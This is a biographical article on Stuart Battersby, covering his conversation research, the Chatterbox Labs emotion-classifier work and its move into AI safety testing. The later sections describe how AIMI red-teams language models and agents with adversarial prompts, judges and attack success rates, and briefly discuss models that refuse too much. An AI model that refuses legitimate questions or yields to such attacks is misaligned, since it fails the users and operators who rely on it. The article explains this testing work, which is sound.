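# Stuart Battersby: career from conversation research to AI safety testing

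## Education and doctoral research on conversation, 2003 to 2011

Stuart Battersby is a computer scientist in the United Kingdom who works on testing the safety of artificial intelligence. He earned a doctorate at Queen Mary, University of London, with a thesis on how people move their heads and hands in three-person conversations. He then became co-founder and chief technology officer of Chatterbox Labs, a company that first analysed social media messages and later wrote software to test AI systems. Red Hat, an open source software company, bought Chatterbox Labs in December 2025. His Red Hat staff biography, *Stuart Battersby*, gives his current title as AI safety and model evaluation architect and credits him with two AI patents.

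A few terms are needed to understand his later work. A model is a program that learns its behaviour from data rather than following hand-written rules. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as happy and angry messages. Predictive AI means models that produce a score, category or forecast, such as a credit decision. Generative AI means models that produce text, images or other content, and a large language model is one that produces text. A guardrail is a filter that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks the unwanted ones. Red teaming is testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. According to Channel Insider's *Red Hat Brings AI Safety Into the Open With Chatterbox Labs*, Chatterbox Labs came to sell guardrails and tests for both predictive and generative models. His doctoral research had almost nothing to do with these technologies or with testing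 them.

### Degrees

*Dr Stuart Battersby*, on the profile site The Org, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science at Swansea University from 2003 to 2006, a master's in "Advanced Methods of Computer Science" at Queen Mary, finished in 2007, and a PhD there from 2007 to 2011. That profile is the only source for the bachelor's and master's degrees. The PhD dates are better supported, because Battersby signed the declaration in his thesis, *Moving Together* (Battersby, 2011), on 3 June 2011, and the earliest conference paper he lists there dates from May 2008, which fits a start in 2007. The Org lists the PhD under cognitive science, but on his papers he gave his address as Queen Mary's School of Electronic Engineering and Computer Science.

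The thesis names no supervisor or funder, and its acknowledgements page says only "Coming soon...". Patrick Healey, now professor of human interaction at Queen Mary, is the obvious guess for supervisor because he co-wrote eight of the nine papers that Battersby lists as related publications. His staff page, Queen Mary University of London's *Prof Pat Healey*, lists joint papers with Battersby but doesn't mention supervision.

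### Three people instead of two

The thesis opens with an office scene in which Bob tells Claire how a bus drenched him on the way in, while Ann, who walked with him, stands by. Bob has to keep Claire's attention, but he may also need to ask Ann for a detail he has forgotten. When he turns to Ann, Claire has to understand that the story has paused, not ended. This problem does not arise between two people, because whoever is not speaking is the listener. With three, the speaker has to manage both an addressee and a side participant, who is part of the conversation but is not the person the speaker is addressing.

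Much of the earlier work on gesture and gaze dealt with pairs, or with one person retelling a cartoon to a camera. In pairs, people use gaze to manage much of the conversation. Gaze is less useful to a speaker in a group, because nobody can look at two people at once. It is also hard to read in peripheral vision. In *Head and Hand Movements in the Orchestration of Dialogue*, Battersby and Healey (2010) cite perception research in which people could judge eye direction only within about 4 degrees of the centre of their own vision, but could judge head direction up to 90 degrees from it. Battersby therefore measured head and hand movements.

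Battersby used motion capture in a laboratory at Queen Mary. Twelve infrared cameras tracked reflective markers on each person's clothes and baseball cap, and a computer combined the flat images into three-dimensional positions 60 times a second. Video cameras recorded at the same time.

The main recordings came from a tuition task and totalled 2 hours and 54 minutes. Thirty-three students sat on stools in eleven groups of three. Two of them taught the third either a short Java program or a system of government (Jersey, Indonesia or Saudi Arabia), from memory and without pen or paper, and a test followed. They swapped roles until everyone had been the learner once. Battersby picked this material because it has no natural layout in space. In a pilot he had asked people to describe their houses, but he had to drop the idea. Someone who gestures to the left for the lounge may do so because the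 lounge is on the left, regardless of who is listening.

A second set of recordings came from Mary Lavelle, a fellow doctoral student who was studying conversation in people with schizophrenia. Battersby used only the recordings of her control groups, which included 45 people and lasted 1 hour 49 minutes in total. The groups discussed a moral puzzle about which passenger to throw out of a falling hot air balloon. Nobody in this task was a teacher or a learner, so a pattern found in both sets of recordings is less likely to be a by-product of teaching.

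Battersby marked the speech by hand, but his software identified nodding and gesturing from the marker positions, using programmed rules rather than a trained classifier. For nodding, it kept only vertical head movement between 1 and 4 cycles a second, which removes swaying and trembling, and then applied a minimum speed and duration. A person counted as gesturing when the faster of their two hands moved more than one standard deviation above that person's own average. Some of the thresholds came from earlier studies of head movement, and Battersby described the nodding measure as an approximation.

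### Conversations that never happened

Researchers had held since the 1960s that people in conversation move in time with one another. An influential 1966 study by Condon and Ogston used film of three pairs, annotated frame by frame. Battersby suspected that some of the apparent coordination was an artefact. People tire at similar rates, and every lesson has a beginning and an end, so two people in separate lessons might well nod at similar moments.

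To find out, he built artificial conversations. The software split every group into individuals and shuffled them into new groups of three, discarding any that contained the same person twice or two people from the same original conversation. It then cut each group's three recordings to the length of the shortest and aligned their starts. The members of each new group were at about the same stage of the same kind of task, but they had not been talking to each other. In a stricter version, he also scrambled the time order, which removed the shared timing as well. He ran each procedure 100 times and averaged the results.

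For every frame, he used logistic regression to compare one person's behaviour with that of the other two. This yields an odds ratio. If *p* is the probability that Ann is nodding, her odds of nodding are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds ratio is her odds when somebody else is nodding divided by her odds when nobody else is. A ratio of 1 means no relation, a ratio above 1 means people tend to show the behaviour at the same time, and a ratio below 1 means they tend not to.

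| Behaviour | Task | Real groups | Artificial groups | Scrambled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Tuition | 0.080 | 0.937 | 1.001 |
| Speaking | Balloon | 0.126 | 0.974 | 1.001 |
| Nodding | Tuition | 1.160 | 1.018 | 1.000 |
| Nodding | Balloon | 1.151 | 1.027 | 0.999 |
| Gesturing | Tuition | 0.890 | 1.055 | 1.001 |
| Gesturing | Balloon | 0.787 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

It is well known that people avoid talking over each other. They also avoid gesturing over each other, though much less strictly, and they tend to nod together. In the artificial groups, the ratios were within about 6 per cent of 1, and scrambling removed the remaining difference. Battersby concluded that most of the coordination comes from the interaction itself and a smaller part from the structure of the task. In the lessons, people nodded most in the first quarter, when the instructors were usually presenting their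 material. In the balloon discussions, nodding increased towards the end, possibly because the group was reaching agreement.

Apart from the effect for speech, these effects are small. In the tuition recordings, a person was speaking 58.0 per cent of the time when both of the others were silent, and 10.4 per cent when one of them was talking. A person was nodding 19.3 per cent of the time when nobody else was, and 21.6 per cent when somebody else was. Battersby's tiny p-values add little evidence, because the regression treats each frame as an independent observation when frames a sixtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. The contrast with the artificial groups is better evidence, as is the agreement between two quite different tasks.

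He then classed the listener the speaker's head pointed towards as the "primary recipient" and the other as secondary, keeping only the stretches with exactly one speaker, roughly 70 per cent of the talk. Primary recipients' odds of nodding were 1.26 times those of secondary recipients in the tuition task, but only 1.06 times in the balloon task. When the learner spoke, the silent instructor faced the learner 84 per cent of the time. When the other instructor spoke, the silent one still faced the learner 60 per cent of the time, more often than the speaker. Battersby interpreted this as the two instructors acting as a team, with the silent one watching whether the learner was following.

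### Holding two listeners at once

For the last part of the thesis, Battersby watched the videos to find out what people were using these movements for, which he could not learn from frame counts. One example had already been described in *The Interactional Geometry of a Three-way Conversation* (Healey and Battersby, 2009). An instructor is listing the parts of a music-player program for the learner. She holds her left hand out towards him and counts along its fingers with her right. She gets one name wrong, "add to track", and stops to ask whether it should be "add track". As she asks, she turns her head to her fellow instructor and points at him with her right hand, while her left hand stays in front of the learner, as if to keep the list open. She answers her own question before her colleague can speak, turns her head and right hand back to the learner, and only then lowers her left hand.

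Battersby named this a simultaneous engagement event. The speaker keeps the first listener engaged with a gesture while she consults the second, rather than dealing with them in turn. To count such events, he used a broader rule that included any visible turn of the speaker's head or gesture, relative to the listeners, during a gesture. He found 308 in the tuition recordings, one every 34 seconds on average. Only the head turned in 184 of them, and only the hand in 33. Both turned in the other 91, where it is less obvious that the speaker always keeps the first listener engaged. A second coder checked 25 events and agreed well with him (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

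To test whether the listeners reacted, Battersby compared the 5.39 seconds after each event with the same interval after random moments of ordinary speech.

| What the speaker did | Listener turned head | Listener nodded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 45.0% | 72.3% |
| Any event | 54.6% | 79.0% |
| Turned head only | 50.9% | 77.0% |
| Turned head and hand | 58.8% | 78.4% |
| Turned hand only | 65.0% | 92.5% |

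Listeners also reacted sooner, after 2.3 seconds rather than 2.9. When the speaker turned only the head, neither measure differed statistically significantly from ordinary speech, which goes against the idea that people automatically look where a speaker looks. Battersby and Healey cite an earlier eye-tracking study of pairs in which the listener watched the speaker's face 96 per cent of the time and the gestures 0.5 per cent, which makes the hand results even more surprising.

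The evidence for the advantage of hands over heads is limited, as it includes only 33 hand-only events. The 2010 paper, which drew on the same sessions but counted 287 events, reported a significant difference between hand turns and head turns on both measures. In the thesis, the difference remained significant for nodding but not for head turns, where p was 0.098 and Battersby's threshold was 0.05. Healey and Battersby had earlier recorded nine people for 25 minutes and found 61 events. The side participant turned to the speaker after 63 per cent of these events, while the addressee turned away after only 16 per cent. This contrast did not appear with eleven groups, in which primary and secondary recipients turned their heads at almost exactly the same rate.

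Battersby also argued that these events depend on people being in the same room. In his view, when a speaker on a video call that connects people through separate two-way channels points at one listener, the other listener cannot tell who is being pointed at. This is plausible, but he did not test it, because everyone he recorded sat in the same laboratory.

### Software for other people's conversations

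Lavelle lent Battersby her data and also used his programs. In her doctoral study, *Nonverbal communication in schizophrenia* (Lavelle, 2011), she examined, among other things, whether people coordinate their movements less when one of the group has a diagnosis of schizophrenia. In her declaration she takes responsibility for the design, data collection and analyses, and credits Christopher Frauenberger and Battersby with designing and coding the software that ran the analyses. The evidence for this early engineering work therefore does not depend on Battersby's own account. She also calls him "Dr", which supports 2011 as the year of his doctorate. The collaboration continued after his studies, and Queen Mary University of London lists a 2013 conference paper by Healey, Lavelle, Howes, Battersby and McCabe.

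In the thesis's closing chapter, Battersby considered possible engineering uses for his findings. Video-call software would need some way to show whom a speaker is addressing, but he could not readily see how to reproduce the way speakers engage two listeners at once. Interactive tabletops could display information in front of both listeners when a speaker engages them together. Designers of animated conversational characters could also use the patterns, though he called translating them into such designs "non-trivial".

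He gave more detail on automated conversation analysis, meaning programs that follow a meeting and, for example, write the minutes. Such a program has to identify who is speaking, which is often unclear from microphones alone. Battersby proposed feeding nods and gestures into a predictive model along with the sound. He warned against assuming that the speaker is the person everybody is facing, because the silent instructors in his study often faced the learner rather than the colleague who was talking.

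A program of this kind also has to work out where one topic ends and the next begins, and Battersby suggested using the places where speakers gesture. In the Java lessons, instructors laid out a program's structure in the air with their hands, then referred to a part by pointing back to the spot where they had put it. One learner copied the layout from the instructor's perspective, without swapping left and right. A system that tracked those spots might be able to tell which part of the program people were discussing. Battersby did not build one, and the company he later co-founded worked from written messages, which have no gestures to track.

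## The university spin-out and the analysis of tweets, 2010 to about 2013

Battersby founded Chatterbox Analytics with Matthew Purver, a lecturer in his research group at Queen Mary. Purver writes in *User:Mpurver*, his profile on a wiki for computational linguists, that he came from Stanford in 2009, where he had worked on a system for understanding meetings. The system was meant to detect when people made decisions or took on tasks, which is close to the automated conversation analysis that Battersby discussed at the end of his thesis. Chatterbox worked on Twitter messages instead.

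Battersby explained in *Wayra Startup Story* that the idea behind the company was to treat social media messages as "threads of excitement which groups of people build together". He thought other people treated them as a stream of unrelated texts. The software was meant to show a large organisation who had started a discussion, who had joined in and what it was about.

### When the company began

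Published accounts disagree about when the company was founded. *QM entrepreneurs visit Downing Street for high-level technology talks*, published by Queen Mary University of London in January 2012, gives 2010. Five months later, Queen Mary University of London (2012) gave 2011 when it announced a prize for the company. Red Hat, Purver and *Red Hat Goes Shopping for AI Safety, Comes Home With Chatterbox Labs*, from the trade site FOSS Force, also give 2011.

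Chatterbox Labs was incorporated on 24 November 2011 as Chatterbox Analytics Ltd, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for CHATTERBOX LABS LTD (07860307)*. Its first director was a technology transfer manager at Queen Mary, and Battersby and Purver joined the board four days later, according to Companies House's *People for CHATTERBOX LABS LTD (07860307)*.

The two men were already in business a week before the registration, when Techli's *Chatterbox Analytics Launches Private Beta and Cuts Through Social Network Noise* (2011) reported that they were offering a trial version to corporate clients in London and called Battersby co-founder and chief technology officer. They may have started the project in 2010, while Battersby was still a doctoral student, but only the January 2012 announcement supports that date.

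Much of the early money came from public or university funds. Queen Mary University of London's *Impact template (REF3a)*, its submission to the national assessment of university research, reports that the university gave the spin-out £53,000 to prove the concept and £10,000 for innovation. Purver's research page at the university also lists two grants from the Technology Strategy Board, a government innovation agency. The first, in 2011–12, was for testing the market, and the second, in 2012–13, was for building a prototype.

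In June 2012, Chatterbox won a place at Wayra Academy, a start-up programme run by the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica. Queen Mary University of London said that Chatterbox had beaten more than 1,000 other start-ups to one of 16 places. It valued the funding at around £40,000, including office space on Tottenham Court Road. Battersby wrote that he and Purver were strong in research and technology but needed commercial guidance. They also hoped to sell to O2, Telefónica's British mobile network.

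### The sentiment detector and Intel's supercomputer

Chatterbox offered two related products, the analytics service for brands and a sentiment detector that other companies could connect to their own software. The detector classified short texts, such as tweets, as positive or negative.

Battersby and Purver also put their sentiment engine into an iPhone app called Sentimental. It located the user, collected public tweets from within two miles and reported how happy people nearby were and which topics they were happy or unhappy about. Queen Mary University of London called the data "unbiased", in contrast to surveys and opinion polls. That was wrong, because people who tweet in public are not a representative sample of a neighbourhood. Purver explained that the engine learned from Twitter users instead of from keywords chosen by an analyst, so it could pick up their misspellings and odd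 turns of phrase.

Learning of this kind takes a lot of text and computing power. In 2011 the chip maker Intel set up a free computing cluster for small firms in east London. Silicon UK's *Tech City Firms Get Intel Supercomputer* put its capacity at 2.25 teraflops, or 2.25 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Chatterbox was the first company to use the cluster and, at the time of that article, the only one, though Intel expected about 250 within a year. Battersby said the company used it to train its detector on millions of tweets and to experiment with different settings.

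Battersby reported that these experiments raised the detector's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, "representing a 33.3 per cent decrease in error rates". The arithmetic is right, since errors fell from 15 to 10 in every 100 messages. But his announcement gave no details of the test, and the result depends heavily on which messages the company used and who decided the correct answers. Buyers had little information for judging such products. *Benchmarking Twitter Sentiment Analysis Tools* (Abbasi, Hassan and Dhar, 2014) compared 20 of them because it remained "unclear how well these tools really work".

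The Intel trial led to the founders visiting 10 Downing Street on 10 January 2012 for a round-table discussion on how technology could increase British output and jobs. David Willetts, the minister for universities and science, and Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, also took part. The organisers asked Battersby to comment on the work with Intel. In its report of the visit, Queen Mary University of London sought consumer brands willing to try the analytics service and said that the company planned to extend it to Facebook and the Chinese site Weibo.

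### Emoticons and hashtags as labels

In April 2012 the founders published a much more detailed account of how to train such a classifier, *Experimenting with Distant Supervision for Emotion Classification* (Purver and Battersby, 2012). It went beyond positive and negative to six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust). They thanked the Technology Strategy Board for the same grant that had paid for Chatterbox's market testing. The paper does not describe the commercial product, but its method matches Purver's earlier description of the engine in the iPhone app.

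A classifier normally learns from examples that people have labelled by hand, which is slow and expensive. Distant supervision instead takes the labels from markers already in the data. If a tweet ends with ":-)", the program labels it as happy, and if it has a hashtag naming an emotion, the program uses that emotion as the label. Nobody has to read the tweets, so the training set can be very large. But a marker may not mean what the researcher assumes.

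Purver and Battersby trained linear support vector machines, a standard type of classifier at the time, using single words as the evidence. In its simplest form, such a classifier gives a message the score

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *x*₁ is 1 if the first word in the vocabulary appears in the message and 0 if it doesn't, *w*₁ is the weight of that word, and *b* is a constant. A happiness classifier labels a message "happy" if the score is above zero and "not happy" if it is below. Training finds weights that put the two groups of messages on opposite sides of zero, with as wide a gap between them as possible. The classifier ignores word order, so "not sad, just happy" and "not happy, just sad" get the same score. It also cannot use a word that was missing from its training data, a limitation that large language models have since largely removed.

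They deleted the marker from each message before training. Otherwise the classifier could have relied on ":-)" alone. It would then have scored almost perfectly on other messages with emoticons but been useless on messages without them.

When they trained and tested on messages with emoticons, accuracy was about 75 to 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the other words in a tweet help to predict which emoticon the writer used, but people who use a certain emoticon may also share slang, an age group or favourite subjects, and a classifier could succeed by learning those.

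Purver and Battersby therefore trained classifiers on messages with one kind of marker, emoticons or hashtags, and tested them on messages with the other. Learning the habits of emoticon users helps little with classifying messages that have hashtags, so a classifier that still works is more likely to have learned something about the emotion itself.

| Emotion | Trained on emoticons, tested on hashtags | Trained on hashtags, tested on emoticons |
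|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 68.7% | 61.2% |
| Sadness | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Anger | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| Fear | 58.9% | 55.9% |
| Surprise | 51.8% | 53.1% |
| Disgust | 55.4% | 51.5% |

Accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from the markers. It stayed clearly above chance for happiness, sadness and anger, but was barely above chance for surprise.

The classifier trained on "fear" emoticons scored 65.0 per cent on messages with sadness hashtags, better than it did on fear and almost as well as the classifier trained on sadness. The "surprise" classifier did better on sadness, anger, fear and disgust than on surprise. Purver and Battersby suggested that people may express these emotions in similar words, or several at once, which would make the categories hard to separate whatever the labels. Alternatively, the emoticons may be so vague that the training messages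 for "surprise" contained a mixture of emotions.

### Checking the labels with people

To test whether the markers matched the emotions readers saw, Purver and Battersby paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 1,000 tweets. The tweets had all originally contained emoticons and were spread evenly over the six classes. The researchers left out tweets with hashtags because a word like "#angry" would have given the workers the answer. Three people judged each tweet, and all three agreed on the main emotion in only 47 per cent of cases.

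Purver and Battersby tested their classifiers only on the tweets with unanimous labels, which left 266 examples of happiness but just 12 each of fear and surprise. Accuracy is misleading when the numbers are this uneven, so they used precision and recall instead. For fear, precision is the share of messages the classifier marks as fearful that are fearful, and recall is the share of fearful messages that it finds. The F-score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

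| Emotion | F-score, trained on emoticons | F-score, trained on hashtags |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| Sadness | 54.5% | 60.4% |
| Anger | 46.7% | 65.9% |
| Fear | 12.3% | 18.0% |
| Surprise | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Disgust | 12.5% | 11.8% |

Emoticons were better training labels for happiness, and hashtags were better for sadness and anger. Hashtags did better on those two even though every test message came from somebody who had used an emoticon, which should have favoured the classifiers trained on emoticons. Keeping only the unanimous cases removed the tweets that people found difficult, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on ordinary tweets.

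The classifiers for fear wrongly marked far too many messages as fearful. The one trained on emoticons found 63.6 per cent of the fearful messages, but its precision was 6.8 per cent, so about 93 of every 100 messages it marked as fearful were not. Purver and Battersby were reluctant to draw strong conclusions about fear, surprise and disgust, and they were right, because there were so few examples. A single message changes the recall for fear by at least eight percentage points.

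A web survey of 492 people gave better evidence that the emoticons were partly to blame. Respondents matched each emoticon to one of the six emotions or chose "Not Sure". For the basic smile, 94.9 per cent chose happiness, and for the basic frown, 91.3 per cent chose sadness. But 89.2 per cent chose surprise for ":-o", which Purver and Battersby had used as a label for fear, following an earlier master's thesis at Queen Mary. Most people were unsure about ":|", the other fear emoticon. The "fear" classifier was therefore trained largely on messages that most respondents would not have called fearful.

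Readers were also unsure about the emoticons for anger, surprise and disgust. The survey was limited because Purver and Battersby recruited respondents through Twitter, Facebook and academic mailing lists, and schoolchildren they spoke to interpreted the symbols very differently. Purver and Battersby concluded that the method worked for happiness, sadness and anger, that hashtags were more promising for fine distinctions, and that the remaining emotions needed less ambiguous labels. A Queen Mary University of London web page that mapped the city's mood from live tweets showed only happiness, sadness and anger. The university described the page as using its "statistical emotion analysis tools".

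### A new name and a new chief executive

On 11 October 2013 Chatterbox Analytics became Chatterbox Labs, the name it kept when it moved on to testing AI models. Danny Coleman took over as chief executive that year, according to FOSS Force. He joined the board on 25 February 2014.

Purver left the board on 28 August 2014, the same day as the university's technology transfer manager, leaving Battersby and Coleman as the company's only directors. Companies House gives no reason for either departure. Purver stayed in academic research and continued to study social media, including in a 2016 project on what patients wrote about their care on Twitter. He is now professor of computational linguistics at Queen Mary and head of its Computational Linguistics Lab.

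## From text analytics to testing AI models, about 2013 to 2025

In 2012, Chatterbox Labs offered its Twitter software to market research and public relations agencies, according to Queen Mary University of London. The company kept promoting text analysis for at least four years after Purver left in 2014. Craft's undated company profile, *Chatterbox Labs*, describes a broader business in "audience segmentation and path 2 purchase technology", meaning sorting customers into groups and tracing the steps that lead them to buy. The company sold only through partners, who received the full source code so they could run the software on their own premises or in a private cloud.

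The latest dated evidence of Chatterbox Labs' text analytics business is its blog post *Stop Overlooking Unstructured Data*, whose web address contains a timestamp from October 2018. By then the company had moved on from tweets to documents such as patient notes and insurance claims.

### The change of business

insideBIGDATA's *Addressing AI Trust, Systemic Bias & Transparency as Business Priorities* (2020) is the earliest dated description of AI Model Insights (AIMI). The trade site ran the short article on 26 September after Battersby got in touch. AIMI tested a customer's AI models for bias, weak points and decisions that nobody could explain.

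The company therefore changed direction, at least in public, between October 2018 and September 2020. The research firm Gartner named it a "Cool Vendor" in AI governance in 2020 (Deloitte, 2021), which fits those dates. Nobody at the company seems to have explained the decision in public. Its sales argument in 2020 was that regulators were fining companies for misusing AI, biased systems were damaging brands, and managers did not understand their own automated decisions. Those worries may have made testing easier to sell than text analysis, but that is a guess.

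The new business kept some features of the old one. Clients still got the source code, now so that they could explain an algorithm to a regulator. The company also still sold through partners. In March 2021 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte announced Model Insights for Trustworthy AI, a product under its own brand that it had built on AIMI and would offer to clients from April. Battersby also already had some experience looking for faults in models. He and Purver had spent much of their 2012 paper working out whether their classifiers had learned about emotions or only about emoticons.

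In its October 2025 announcement, *New product release* (2025), Chatterbox Labs claimed to have been leading the way in AI security and safety testing "for over a decade", which would mean since 2015 or earlier. The dated evidence supports about half that time, unless the company was counting tests of its own classifiers.

### How AIMI tested predictive models

AIMI divided its tests into "pillars". In 2020 there were five: Explain, Trace, Action, Fairness and Vulnerabilities. The company later listed eight in *Chatterbox Labs*, its entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI: Explain, Actions, Fairness, Robustness, Trace, Testing, Imitation and Privacy.

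The entry doesn't define its terms, but FOSS Force described some of the checks on predictive models. AIMI put a model in unusual situations, altered its inputs slightly, looked for bias and estimated how likely the model was to reveal private data. "Imitation" probably refers to a known kind of theft, in which someone sends a model many inputs and trains a copy on its answers.

The company did not show its source code to the public, so outsiders cannot check how AIMI calculated its figures. The basic way to test a model from outside is simple, though. Suppose a bank's model gives each loan application a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves scores of 0.50 or more. The tester cannot look inside the model but can submit applications and read the scores. If *f* is the model, *x* is an application and *x′* is the same application with one detail changed, then

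effect of the change = *f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)

In an example with invented figures, an applicant earns £30,000, owes £5,000 and scores 0.46, so the bank turns her down. The tester resubmits her application three times, changing one detail each time.

| Change to the application | New score | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up by £50 | 0.47 | +0.01 | Refuse |
| Debt down by £1,500 | 0.53 | +0.07 | Approve |
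| Sex changed from female to male | 0.55 | +0.09 | Approve |

An extra £50 of income barely changes the score. If it had raised the score to 0.60, the model would not be robust. Paying off £1,500 of debt would get her the loan, which is useful advice for an applicant and may be what the company meant by "Actions". But the model would also approve her if she were a man with the same finances, and her sex affects the score more than £1,500 of debt does. This makes the model unfair and partly explains the refusal.

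Testing one applicant proves little, so a tester repeats the exercise with thousands of applications. Even then, this test can miss unfairness. If the bank removes sex from the data, changing an applicant's sex doesn't affect the score, but the model may still give women lower scores by penalising part-time work. To catch that, the tester has to compare the scores of men and women who are equally likely to repay.

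Testing this way requires no knowledge of a model's internal design, so the same software can test models from any supplier. The company called this being model-agnostic and advertised its independence. VMware, a cloud software company that worked with Chatterbox Labs, published *TAP Partner Feature* shortly before the European Union's AI Act took effect. The post argues that the tools used to build a model should not also evaluate it, because "one must not grade their own homework". AIMI did not build models, so it was independent of the models it tested. It produced separate reports for data scientists, for legal and compliance staff, and for the executives who had to approve a model. A companion product, AI Data Insights (AIDI), checked data before it was used to build a model.

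### Patents and outside roles

Red Hat credits Battersby as the inventor on two AI patents but gives no number, date or title for either. In the OECD catalogue, Chatterbox Labs called AIMI and AIDI its "two patented products". The two patents may well relate to those products, though the company did not say which parts it had patented or name an inventor.

insideBIGDATA was already calling AIMI patented in September 2020. If that was accurate, the company must have applied for the patent some time earlier, and work on AIMI must have begun well before the first dated description of it.

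There is also little record of Battersby's other public activities. *Stuart Battersby, Chatterbox Labs*, a contributor page on the technology news site VentureBeat, lists him as a guest author and credits his team with building AIMI "from the ground up", but gives no title, date or subject for an article.

According to The Org, the only source for these two policy roles, Battersby joined the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI in 2022 and ART/1, the British Standards Institution's committee on AI, in 2023. The formal members of all-party groups are MPs and peers, so he presumably took part as an outside expert or on behalf of his company. ART/1 would have been closer to his daily work, because it prepares the British contribution to international AI standards.

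### Generative models and agents

A credit model returns a number, which is easy to compare with another number. A large language model returns text, so a tester needs some other way to score it. AIMI sends the model adversarial prompts, which try to get it to produce something it should refuse to produce. A second program, called a judge, then decides whether each reply breaks the rules. The main result is the attack success rate:

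attack success rate = prohibited replies ÷ adversarial prompts

The earliest dated results from such tests are in a press release, Chatterbox Labs' *Anthropic & Amazon lead the way in AI safety for frontier models* (2024). The company had tested leading models "over many months" in eight categories: fraud, hate speech, illegal activity, misinformation, security and malware, self-harm, explicit content and physical violence. It reported that Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's new Nova models had made the most progress and that all the others failed every category. The announcement does not give the number of prohibited replies that counted as a failure. If one was enough, a model that gave a prohibited reply once in a thousand attempts would get the same result as one that did so every time.

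In the same announcement, Battersby explained that developers build defences into a model and the organisations deploying the model add more around it. He called both layers guardrails, although the word often means only the outer filters. Either layer may have weaknesses, so he wanted testers to examine the whole system as deployed.

Chatterbox Labs also sold guardrails, which according to FOSS Force checked for insecure, toxic or biased content. Red Hat (2025) describes this as real-time monitoring of a model in use, and also lists dashboards that showed executives the risks of all their models together. The guardrails complicate the argument about homework, because a customer who tested them with AIMI would be relying on the same supplier to provide the defence and to assess it.

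In October 2025 the company extended AIMI to agents, which are AI systems that can act through tools such as databases and payment systems. An agent's central model decides whether and how to use a tool. AIMI paired harmful requests with tools and recorded whether the model refused or began to call the tool. It never carried out the action, so the test did no damage.

These results could help a developer choose a model for an agent, but they covered only the model's own defences. The safety of a finished agent also depends on its permissions and the software around the model. Chatterbox Labs acknowledged part of this when it said the test would show which models needed the most additional security work.

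### Testing Amazon's Nova 2 during training

The fullest account of AIMI in use comes from Amazon's work on Nova 2, a family of four models that together handle text, images, video and speech. After seeing an assessment of its earlier Nova models, Amazon brought in Chatterbox Labs while it was still training their successors. Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues described the arrangement in a short report, *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, and gave more detail in a poster, *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*. Two of the four authors worked for Amazon and the other two were Battersby and Coleman, so supplier and customer wrote both accounts together. Neither text gives an actual attack success rate.

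Outside testers often see a model only when it is finished or nearly finished. On Nova 2, they tested every major checkpoint (a version saved partway through training), while Amazon still had time to fix the problems they found. Sending an unfinished model to another company is slow and sometimes impossible, so Amazon ran AIMI inside its own network.

A testing team with members from both companies ran the evaluations. It gave a separate training team general findings, such as the overall result and a description of the attack techniques. The two teams met "bi-weekly" (either twice a week or every two weeks). Dupuy and colleagues report that nobody at Amazon, including its staff on the testing team, had access to the test prompts. If the trainers had used those prompts, the model might have learned to refuse them and little else.

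This precaution seems to have helped, but it is hard to tell how much. Nova 2 also improved on separate internal tests, which is better evidence than a rising score on AIMI alone. But Amazon did not train a comparison model without AIMI's feedback, and Dupuy and colleagues do not attribute all of the improvement to AIMI. When Red Hat, by then the software's owner, summarised the work in early 2026, it called the testing one component of Amazon's wider safety measures and said that no testing can guarantee safety in every use.

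AIMI did not give up after one refusal. It kept modifying a prompt until the model gave a prohibited reply or the software ran out of modifications, and it could combine several kinds of attack. This is a demanding test, but it also makes the attack success rate hard to compare with other people's figures. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then

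1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model refuses 98 per cent of individual attempts (*p* = 0.02) and a tester makes 20 attempts (*k* = 20), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 33 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual figure would differ, but a tester who tries more variations will generally report that a model is less safe.

The poster plots the attack success rate against results on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. The model got better at the software task as training went on, but an intermediate version resisted attacks slightly better than a later one. Adding more safety data did not bring a proportional gain in safety.

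One reason is that a model can also refuse too much. In Red Hat's example, it should refuse to give instructions for illegal weapons but still answer an academic question about chemistry. Trainers who add examples to prevent needless refusals, or to make the model follow instructions more closely, may make it easier to manipulate.

Averages also hid weaknesses. The two latest versions had similar average attack success rates but were vulnerable to different techniques. As an invented example, suppose two techniques each succeed 10 per cent of the time against one version, but 1 per cent and 19 per cent of the time against another. Both versions average 10 per cent, but an attacker who finds the better technique will succeed almost twice as often against the second. The poster has a chart of the real results. At this point the report, which reads like a draft, has only a question about whether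 there is a data point to support the claim.

As the models changed, the judge began to misclassify certain replies, so the testers also updated it to keep its accuracy above 95 per cent. Even that accuracy can be too low when prohibited replies are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 replies are prohibited and the judge classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it flags 19 of the 20 prohibited replies but also 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. The measured attack success rate is then 6.8 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, and most of the flagged replies are acceptable. Battersby had run into the same problem in 2012 with the classifier for fear.

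Changing the judge during the project could also distort comparisons between versions of Nova 2, because a lower attack success rate might come from the new judge instead of a safer model. The testers could rule this out by rescoring the old replies with the new judge, but Dupuy and colleagues do not mention doing so.

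## Red Hat and the asago project, December 2025 to 2026

Red Hat announced on 16 December 2025 that it had bought Chatterbox Labs. Red Hat, a North Carolina company owned by IBM, sells supported versions of open source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and share. Its main products include a version of the Linux operating system and OpenShift, a platform for running applications across many servers. A newer line, Red Hat AI, lets organisations run AI models on their own computers or in the cloud.

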